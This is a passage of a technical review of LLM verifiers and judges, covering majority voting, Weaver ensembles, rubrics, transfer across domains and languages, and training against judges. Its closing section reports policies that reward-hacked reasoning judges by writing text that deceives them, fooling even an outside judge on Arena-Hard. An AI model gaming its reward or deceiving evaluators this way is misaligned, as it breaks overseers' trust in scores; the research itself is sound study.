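For problems with a short final answer, developers can do without a verifier by sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal et al., 2025) compared this with generating fewer solutions and having a GenRM-style verifier choose the best one, averaging over several rationales per solution.

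The same model solved the problems and checked the solutions, so the cost depends mainly on how much text it writes. With S solutions and V rationales for each, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a rationale relative to a solution. For the trained verifiers λ was 2, so a solution with 32 rationales costs 65 units. Eight such solutions cost as much as 520 solutions without any checking. The formula leaves out the cost of reading each solution again, which slightly favors the verifier.

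The verifier needed fewer solutions than majority voting but more compute. With 32 rationales per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions. But generating and verifying each solution took 65 times the compute of generating it alone, so the total was about 16 times as high. Over all the combinations that Singhi and colleagues tried, the verifier needed 8 times the compute of majority voting to match it.

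| Model | Problems | Compute to catch up | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
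| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | GPQA Diamond | Not stated | 256× | 2.5% |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions. Some of the gains are tiny, since the MATH experiments used 128 problems, which makes a 1.7% gain about two problems, and the GPQA experiment used only 64. The amount of compute verification needed to catch up with majority voting is more informative, and majority voting was the better choice for every model on a small compute budget.

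The verifier eventually does better than majority voting because voting stops improving, at around 128 solutions in the main experiment. If 30% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and 45% reach the same wrong one, more samples only make voting more likely to choose the wrong answer. A good verifier can still pick the right one. The most common answer is wrong more often on hard problems, and on the hardest level of MATH the trained verifier achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over majority voting.

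Improving the verifier reduced the compute it needed. Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy when it was trained on rationales from GPT-4o than when it was only prompted. Singhi and colleagues found that a verifier usually needed at least 32 rationales per solution to do well, which suggests that single rationales were unreliable. They expect better verifiers to need fewer. All of these models are old, so a current judge might match majority voting with much less compute, although majority voting would also benefit from current models' better solutions.

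A developer who does use a verifier also has to divide the compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many rationales for each one. For the other two models Singhi and colleagues tested, the best number of solutions also grew faster than the best number of rationales per solution.

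Majority voting doesn't work for essays or medical advice because no two responses are identical. For these tasks, the alternatives to a better verifier are using the existing one with less compute or combining several.

One way to use fewer resources is to reserve the stronger check for uncertain cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that can rely on a weak check or use a strong one, such as inspection by the user. It proves that the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts responses whose scores on the weak check are above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check. The same approach could combine two of the designs in the first table. If a direct score settled 80% of cases and the rest went to 32 rationales, the system would use an average of 1,025 + 0.2 × 25,000, or about 6,000 units, a quarter of what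 it would use with 32 rationales every time. This only works if the direct scores are well calibrated, because a confident mistake never reaches the second check.

### How Weaver combines weak verifiers

*Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan, Chen et al., June 2025) combines 33 reward models and judges. It argues that when individual verifiers aren't trustworthy, developers should "trust the pattern of their agreement". On GPQA Diamond, the individual verifiers were right 43% to 62% of the time. When at least 20 of them agreed, their collective decision was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly.

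On three benchmarks, the best and worst verifiers in the full set were 27 to 32 points apart in accuracy, and the gap was as large as 41 points among the smaller models. Weaver therefore gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It first converts every score to a pass or a fail and drops verifiers that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the mix of responses makes that reasonable. It then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree.

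A small example shows how this can work without labels. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and verifiers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. For a verifier that is right with probability a, let s = 2a − 1. Two verifiers then agree with probability

(1 + s₁s₂) / 2.

A and B agree on 74% of responses, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. A developer can calculate from these rates alone that s_A·s_B, s_A·s_C and s_B·s_C are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives s_A² = 0.64, so s_A = 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. But s_A = −0.8 fits equally well, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. Weaver solves a larger version of this problem, with separate rates for how often each verifier passes correct responses and how often it catches flawed ones.

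These rates determine the weights. A pass multiplies the odds that a response is correct by the verifier's pass rate on correct responses divided by its pass rate on flawed ones. For A, that is 0.9/0.1, or 9. If A passes a response while B and C fail it, the odds are 9 × (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5, or a 60% chance that it is correct, although a simple vote would have rejected it.

Weaver needs a few labels to set the pass thresholds and estimate what share of responses are correct. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy averaged 79.0% over four benchmarks. Labels for 1% of the data, or about 5 to 10 questions per benchmark, raised it to 84.5%, and labels for 5% raised it to 87.5%. Labeling all of the data brought no further gain. Logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights from labels, scored 55.9% on GPQA with 1% of the labels, compared with 67.1% for Weaver.

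### Weaver against simpler choices

In the main test, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 100 responses to each question. Choosing among them with Weaver gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on the four benchmarks, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and 91.9% for a perfect verifier. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.7% with a single response.

Weaver's advantage over plain averaging depends on which verifiers are averaged. Averaging the ten reward models with the highest RewardBench scores gave only 69.1%, less than majority voting. But when the researchers used the answer key to choose which verifiers to average, the best plain averages beat majority voting by 15.0 points, almost as much as Weaver's 15.5. With the same verifiers, Weaver's weights added 2.4 to 10.1 points over plain averaging. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having several good verifiers, and the weights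 matter most when a developer can't tell which ones are good.

Three of the benchmarks also allow a comparison between using one verifier repeatedly and using several. MATH500 has competition problems, and MMLU Pro has difficult questions from many subjects.

| Method | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU Pro (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 | 68.3 |
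| Reward model ranked first on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Most accurate reward model | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 | 78.2 |
| Same reward model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 | 77.0 |
| Five most accurate reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 | 82.3 |
| Most accurate judge | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Same judge, five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 | 75.4 |
| Five most accurate judges | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
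| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 |

Running the same verifier with five different prompts lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. The text of the Weaver paper instead reports average gains of about 1 point from repeated scoring, but the effect is small either way. Using five different verifiers added about 4 points.

The most accurate single reward model still gained almost 10 points over majority voting, more than half of Weaver's gain, with a small fraction of the compute. But it is hard to know which reward model to use. The one that ranked first on RewardBench did no better than majority voting, and the most accurate one was evidently chosen using the benchmarks' answers.

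### When errors overlap

The case for ensembles is that repeated sampling can't remove a single verifier's blind spots. A judge that lacks a relevant fact will probably miss the same error in all 32 of its rationales, while a judge with different training might catch it.

This argument works only to the extent that the verifiers' errors differ. Suppose m verifiers have errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

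σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Averaging 33 verifiers reduces the variance to 3% of its original value if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it reduces the variance only to 32%, about what three independent verifiers would achieve, and adding more verifiers could never bring it below 30%. Correlated errors are a practical problem, as Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 pairs of sentences.

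Shared errors also distort accuracy estimates based on agreement. In the example with three verifiers, suppose B and C share some mistakes, so they agree on 66% of responses instead of 56%. Their actual accuracies haven't changed, but the same calculation now puts B's accuracy at 99% instead of 80%, and A's at 74% instead of 90%. As a result, A loses weight even though it is the best verifier.

The Weaver paper reports very low average correlations between its verifiers' scores, about 0.02 to 0.04, as evidence of diversity. These figures are hard to interpret. Two verifiers that were each right 75% of the time, with independent errors and equal numbers of good and bad responses, would have a correlation of 0.25 because both are usually right. The more relevant measure is how often verifiers are wrong together. The paper's other results suggest that verifiers do share errors, since gains shrank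 as the researchers added verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Many of the verifiers also come from the same two model families, Llama and Qwen.

Better single verifiers and ensembles can work together. When the researchers optimized the prompts of individual judges using 250 labeled examples, the share of passed responses that were correct rose by an average of 3.8 points, and by 9 points on MATH500. They describe this as a complement to Weaver. But one much better verifier leaves less for the others to add. A pass from a verifier that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that the response is correct by 19. To outweigh that pass, eight independent verifiers, each right 60% of the time, would all have to fail the response. Weaver's verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so its results don't show how much they would add to a leading judge of 2026.

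### Turning many verifiers into one

Running the whole ensemble takes more than 30 times as much compute as generating the responses. To reduce the compute, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with only 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's final scores from the question and response. It reads both together and outputs a score without writing a rationale. It kept up to 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy while using 99.97% less compute for verification. Including the compute for generating the responses, total compute fell by about 97%.

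However, the small model needs many training examples from the same benchmark. When the researchers trained it on 80% of the GPQA questions and tested it on the rest, it scored 71.8%. With only 5% of the questions, it scored 42.6%, about the same as taking the first response without a verifier. A developer would therefore have to run the full ensemble on a large set of similar questions before the small model became useful.

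## How far the gains carry to other domains

Developers usually test a verifier on a few benchmarks and then use it on other tasks. Those tasks may have harder problems, a different subject, no answer key, text in another language, or responses written by an unfamiliar model. A verifier can work well with one of these changes and fail with another.

The test for whether gains carry over also depends on whether a developer is reusing a trained verifier or a method, such as reasoning before scoring. A trained verifier must still judge well outside its training data, while a method must still improve a judge on the new task, regardless of that judge's training data.

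### Harder problems in the same subject

Zhang and colleagues trained GenRM-CoT, a model that writes a rationale before judging whether a solution is correct, only on grade-school word problems. They then had the 9B version choose among 32 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro to each problem in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Gemini solved 28% of the problems in a single attempt and 44.6% when GenRM-CoT chose the solution.

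A discriminative verifier with the same grade-school training also helped on MATH, but it needed 32 solutions per problem to reach the accuracy that GenRM-CoT reached with about five. The two verifiers were closer on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Test | One attempt | Discriminative verifier chooses | GenRM-CoT chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
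| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having a verifier at all. The extra gain from reasoning grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points to 3.5. But the college and algebra sets have only 100 questions each, so a 3-point gain is about three questions.

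Training on grade-school problems taught GenRM-CoT to check a solution line by line, but it probably didn't teach the model any advanced mathematics. The underlying model, Gemma 2, could already do some. Checking this way works on a harder problem as long as the model can do the mathematics in each line. Larger versions of the verifier did better on MATH than smaller ones, which fits this explanation.

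In one MATH problem, the task is to find the slope and intercept of the line x = 8 + 2t, y = −1 + 3t. The solution under review gave the intercept as −23/2. GenRM-CoT calculated the correct value, −13, and rejected the solution, while the discriminative verifier scored it 0.827. But GenRM-CoT's average score over its rationales was 0.438, compared with 0.0015 for the grade-school problem about the cable package. Many of its rationales must have missed the error, so a developer who accepts every solution above a fixed score would need to reset that threshold for harder problems.

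Later results are mixed. In Singhi and colleagues' study, a trained verifier had its largest relative advantage over majority voting on the hardest MATH problems. But in *Rethinking LLM Judges*, free reasoning didn't significantly help judges grade written solutions to competition problems. Problems can be hard in different ways, and GenRM was tested only on problems with a short final answer.

### Other subjects

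Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested LMUnit on each category of RewardBench 2, using both the general question about helpfulness and a tailored question. Their best results came from a version built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B. They also gave the tailored questions to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general models from 2025.

| Category | What the tailored question asks | LMUnit, general | LMUnit, tailored | Change for Claude | Change for Gemini |
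|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Is it free from factual errors and unsupported claims? | 82.5 | 87.2 | +1.5 | +16.5 |
| Precise instruction following | Does it follow the instruction precisely? | 45.6 | 54.4 | +6.0 | +2.2 |
| Math | Does it reach the correct solution? | 69.4 | 72.7 | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| Safety | Is it safe? | 90.9 | 91.3 | −15.7 | −34.7 |
| Focus | Does it address the specific request? | 93.3 | 96.8 | +7.6 | −8.3 |
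| Ties | Is it correct? | 86.7 | 90.1 | +8.0 | −1.2 |
| Overall score | | 78.1 | 82.1 | +1.0 | −4.8 |

The tailored questions helped LMUnit in every category, but factuality and precise instruction following were the only categories where they helped all three verifiers. A test that works for one judge can hurt another in the same category. The comparison is less reliable for Claude and Gemini because their baseline scores come from ordinary judging instead of the general question, and the two Gemini scores may be from different versions of the model.

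Even with a tailored question, LMUnit was right on only 54.4% of the prompts that test precise instruction following. Many of these prompts set conditions that a program could check exactly, such as avoiding a particular letter. LMUnit's next weakest category was math. Gemini with ordinary judging scored 81.1 in math, well above LMUnit, perhaps because Gemini can work through a problem before answering. On factuality, LMUnit scored 87.2, far above the 65.7 for Gemini with ordinary judging.

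RubricBench shows that the value of a judge's own tests depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies (%) on its difficult pairs.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V3.2, no rubric | DeepSeek-V3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-V3.2, human rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, own rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Science and math | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 | 65.2 | 84.4 |
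| Code | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 59.0 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 | 25.3 | 91.3 |
| Chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 54.4 | 82.1 |

Writing a rubric raised DeepSeek's accuracy by more than 30 points on instruction following and chat. It made no real difference on science and math and slightly lowered accuracy on safety. The gap between a judge's own rubric and a human one was smallest on instruction following, at 8 to 11 points, probably because those prompts state most of their requirements.

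On safety, the gap was about 65 points. With its own rubric, Gemini preferred the response people had rejected about three quarters of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's rubrics leaving out the conditions for refusing, which the human rubrics spelled out. Only about 80 of the pairs are about safety, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Jayarao and colleagues similarly found that a ready-made safety rubric raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on RewardBench's safety category from 71.6% to 84.5%, while reasoning raised it only to 71.7%.

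RubricBench also tests judges trained to reason. RM-R1, which scored 91.4% on RewardBench, got 50.4% on RubricBench's science and math pairs, 49.5% on code and 38.9% on chat. Nemotron-BRRM, a 14B reasoning judge, had similar results. Both did better on safety, at about 60%, than the judges that wrote their own rubrics. The choice of pairs may have lowered their scores, since some pairs were selected because several judge models had made errors when reasoning about them.

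These results can't show whether a judge that learned to reason on math and code can also judge chat, because RM-R1's training included chat. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3's reasoning mode, which was trained largely on problems with checkable answers, although later training also covered general requests. Jayarao and colleagues compared the 4B Qwen3 model's verdicts with and without reasoning, case by case.

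| Category | Right only with reasoning (%) | Right only without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Hard chat | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Safety | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 16.6 | 1.7 |

Reasoning corrected many verdicts on hard chat pairs and introduced relatively few new mistakes. This suggests the skill carries over to chat, at least when one response clearly fails to do what the user asked, as in many of these pairs.

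### Tasks with no answer key

A judge can't learn to grade stories or essays from an answer checker. Human ratings exist for such tasks, but raters seldom write down their reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, had a reasoning model fill in the missing reasons. For each rated text, the model wrote 16 rationales, each ending in a rating, and they kept the first one whose rating matched the human one. They then trained a separate 8B model for each task on the rationales and ratings.

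The table gives the judge's agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau compares how often the two rank a pair of texts in the same order with how often they rank them in opposite orders, so 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Before training | Trained on ratings only | Trained on rationales and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
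| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Summary consistency | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.276 |
| Summary fluency | 0.275 | 0.167 | 0.319 |
| Translation | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

The rationales helped on seven of the eight tasks. If there were no ties, the average improvement would mean the judge would order about 64% of pairs as people did, up from 60%. On the eighth task, story engagement, the judge lost nearly all of its agreement with people. Zhang and colleagues suggest there may have been too few good examples. Engagement is also the most personal of these ratings, so there may be no shared reasoning to learn.

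There is little reason to think that the rationales match what the human raters were thinking. A model that picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts, so a rationale can pass the filter by luck. The comparison with training on ratings alone also doesn't show whether the rationales match the raters' thinking, because the 8B model already reasoned before answering, and training on ratings alone taught it to stop.

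The rationales also helped without any training. Zhang and colleagues used a model to turn them into more detailed instructions and scoring guides, then gave these to four general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average agreement with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. On story engagement, the four models' agreement with one another fell from 0.883 to 0.810 on a measure of consistency, while their agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.380. The original guide had apparently led the models to make the same mistake.

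These results all required human ratings from the task itself. They show that reasoning can help on subjective tasks, but not that a judge can transfer its skill from checkable tasks without new labels. Before the training, the 8B model was already capable at math reasoning, but its agreement with human ratings was low on all eight tasks.

Research proposals are a harder case, because even experts often disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a judge couldn't do well just by recognizing the style of a stronger model. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about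 both and scored them at least two points apart.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The models reasoned at maximum effort and saw the rubric the researchers had used, the two advantages this reference is about. Both seem to have helped Fable 5, whose agreement was 48% at low effort and 46% without the rubric. But it was the only model that improved with more effort both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time.

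Even the 60% may be partly luck. The study tested 19 judges, and if each had chosen at random on 92 pairs, the best score would be nearly 60% on average. Averaging over two prompts and both orders of the proposals makes such luck less likely, and Fable 5's improvement with effort suggests that it has some real skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

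Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to a criterion the rubric had excluded. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for, and under the rubric, the models were not supposed to focus on how well it did so. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on that question in 42% of cases, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions and, by implication, on only about a quarter of the 18 with the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

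A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, which is 10 minutes per proposal in total. The models wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. With more time and better tools, both might do better, and the gap could be larger or smaller than 17 points.

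### Other languages

Jayarao and colleagues also tested the 4B model on a random fifth of M-RewardBench, which contains RewardBench pairs translated into 23 languages.

| Category | Direct verdict (%) | Reasoning mode (%) | Gain | Gain in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.0 | 93.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Hard chat | 56.5 | 67.3 | 10.9 | 18.7 |
| Safety | 78.6 | 83.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 73.3 | 93.6 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
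| Average | 75.6 | 84.5 | 8.9 | 10.5 |

Reasoning raised the average in every language. It helped as much as in English on math and code, but little more than half as much on hard chat. One possible reason is that numbers and code look much the same in every language, while trick questions often depend on exact wording. The judge may misread a subtle phrase in Greek or Hebrew and then reason about the wrong request.

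Reasoning helped most in Persian, which had the lowest average without it and rose from 70.2% to 83.3%. It helped least in simplified Chinese, where the average rose from 75.8% to 80.6%, even though the company behind Qwen is Chinese. On ordinary chat in simplified Chinese, reasoning lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 85.2%. Each of these figures comes from a small sample, so some of the variation between languages is probably noise.

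The experiment used one small model and no rubrics, so it leaves open whether written tests work as well in other languages. A developer would also have to choose whether to write the tests in English or in the language of the response. Because the pairs are translations, they don't show whether a judge accounts for what people in each country expect, such as how formal a reply should be.

### Responses from unfamiliar models

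A verifier can overfit to the mistakes of the models whose responses it was trained on. GenRM's math results can't reveal this problem, because Gemini 1.0 Pro generated both the training and test solutions. LMUnit's results on RewardBench 2 are more reassuring, since that benchmark appeared after LMUnit's first release and includes responses from many models. But the prompts were also new, so the results don't isolate the effect of judging responses from unfamiliar models.

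Better evidence comes from studies that vary which model writes the answers but keep the questions the same. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch fewer errors when a stronger model wrote the answers. Tu and colleagues saw a similar effect when judges also read the answering model's reasoning.

This is relevant to the size of the gains from reasoning and tests, but doesn't measure it. Researchers could measure it by having several models answer the same prompts and comparing how much a rubric or a rationale improves the judge for each model. A test about a specific fact might stay reliable, because the answer to "Does it state the dose?" doesn't depend on which model wrote the response. Tests of clarity or thoroughness seem more likely to fail, since stronger models can be clear and thorough while being wrong.

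### Is there a general reason to expect transfer?

The argument for using tests in every domain assumes that judging a response consists of naming the right criteria and checking the response against them. It also assumes that models check a single criterion more reliably than they judge overall quality, and that they can name the right criteria in any domain. If all three assumptions were true, a judge that wrote its own tests would be more reliable in every domain.

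The first premise is roughly right for many requests, but it leaves out how to weigh the criteria against each other. In a sample of RubricBench pairs, people who applied the human rubrics chose the preferred response 92% of the time, so a handful of criteria was usually enough to identify it. Models had more trouble with the same rubrics. In one case, the user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that both responses failed the quarterback requirement, counted the remaining items and chose the response that met four out of five. In another case, both responses met every item, and the judge broke the tie with its own criterion about healthy hydration. The researchers in *TASTE* also had trouble weighing criteria, and about 21% of their disagreements were about how to value or combine qualities such as importance and novelty.

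The second premise has support, but less than the results with human rubrics suggest. Those rubrics raised accuracy on RubricBench by more than 25 points for every judge, but they also gave the judges the criteria that mattered. That alone could explain the gain, even if checking criteria separately adds nothing. On Asgari and colleagues' security reports, a judge that read the hand-written tests as one paragraph did about as well as one that answered them separately. This suggests that knowing the criteria matters more than checking them one at a time.

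A single criterion can also be hard to check. Correctness is a single criterion, but for a math problem it is nearly the same as overall quality, so isolating it saves the judge little work. Other criteria depend on facts outside the response. A judge can't tell whether a proposed experiment will work, for example, however carefully it reads the proposal. In *TASTE*, the most common identified cause of disagreement, at 23%, was differing expectations about questions like how well a technique would generalize.

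Judges sometimes check a criterion correctly and then ignore the result. One RubricBench rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one and then chose B for its better explanation. A fixed rule for combining the test results would prevent this error, though a rule that requires a response to pass every test would make a faulty test more harmful.

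The third premise is the weakest. On RubricBench, the best method of writing rubrics recovered only about half of the human tests. The value of model-written rubrics also varied by subject, and they did worst on safety, where a wrong verdict can do harm. Models were poor at deciding which tests to be strict about. In ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues, the correlation between a test's strictness and its necessity was 0.31 for human tests and 0.13 for model-written ones.

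Human labels from the new domain can make up for much of this. Support Vector Rubrics nearly matched the human rubrics after learning from 37,000 preference pairs, and the rewritten scoring guides in *Through the Judge's Eyes* used only existing ratings. But when Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' preferences to the prompt, some models improved and others got worse. The models often picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

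A developer who moves a judge to a new domain therefore needs some labeled examples from it, at least to check whether the judge still works. A small set can reveal a large failure, such as the one on safety, where 80 pairs were plenty. Smaller differences take more data, because with 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, as large as most of the gains from reasoning.

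## What happens when a model is trained against the improved judge

On a benchmark, a judge scores a fixed set of responses, but in training the policy writes new responses at every step and shifts toward whatever the judge scores highest. The policy therefore learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as to give better answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the policy's scores rise without any improvement at the task.

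### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak guide

Suppose a judge grades responses from 0 to 9 and gives nearly all of a model's responses a 6. One response in a thousand is worthless but has some feature that earns it a 9. This flaw would barely change the judge's benchmark score, because it affects only about two pairs of responses in a thousand. Best-of-16 sampling from the same model would pick a worthless response on 1.6% of prompts.

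Training can make the rare response common. Policies often train on the same objective as the reasoning judges of 2025, average R − β × D, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. With the usual choice of D (the KL divergence), the best possible policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where p₀(y) is its probability before training. With β = 1, the worthless response becomes 20 times as common, or 2% of all responses. With β = 0.5 it makes up 29%, and with β = 0.3 it makes up 96%. Some developers use no penalty at all.

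This helps explain what Malik and colleagues found with RewardBench 2: accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to choosing a verifier for best-of-N, but for training it is necessary and "not sufficient". They advise developers to reuse the recipe behind a top reward model instead of the model itself. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) had already found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policies trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

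*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out part of the problem: during policy training, a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs, which may look nothing like the benchmark's responses. The mismatch also grows over time because the policy moves steadily further from the responses the reward model learned from, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The most direct test is to train a policy on each judge and compare the results, but this is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did it once in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measuring success by human preferences, to find out which cheaper metrics best predict the outcome.

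### Reasoning judges as a source of reward

The reasoning judges of 2025 became known for their good results on fixed benchmarks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether training against such judges also produces better policies.

They treated one large model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the gold standard, so its scores counted as correct by definition. It graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. The direct judges learned only the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning and then trained with the reward

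1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the large model's score and ŝ is the judge's. This second stage mostly taught them to finish properly, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps, using each judge's expected score as the reward. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on 1,000 new prompts. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and the results for the policies trained against it.

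| Judge | Agreement | Policies, as graded by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Scores keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Scores keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement barely predicted which judges would work. The 14B direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and failed, while the 4B reasoning judge scored almost 4 points lower and appeared to succeed. Skipping the imitation stage lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than a point but made it fail.

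Policies trained against direct judges eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose at first and then collapsed. With larger direct judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but they still collapsed. Penalizing the policies for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

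GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untuned 14B judge from 41.7 to 60.9, presumably because they gave it the large model's criteria. A tuned judge had already learned most of these criteria from the scores, so its agreement rose by only 1.9 points. Neither judge reasoned before scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how rubrics would affect a judge that does.

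Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that the large model generated at low, medium and high effort. Longer reasoning improved results on both measures.

| Effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained on the low-effort judge hacked it more severely than those trained on the medium-effort judge, and the high-effort judge gave the best results on average. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter less training data, which may account for some of the gap. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, still got worse in the end, though less badly than those trained on a direct judge of that size.

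### What the high-scoring policies had learned

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it no longer did what users asked. It had learned to write text that deceives a judge into giving a high score, and it did so consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. This undercuts the study's earlier results, which seemed to strongly support reasoning judges. GPT-OSS-120B's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies found an effective strategy around then.

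The judges already had instructions to look for manipulative outputs and grade them as very poor. Liu and colleagues tried several stronger warnings about this particular pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The deceptive policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where this 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 was level with o3.

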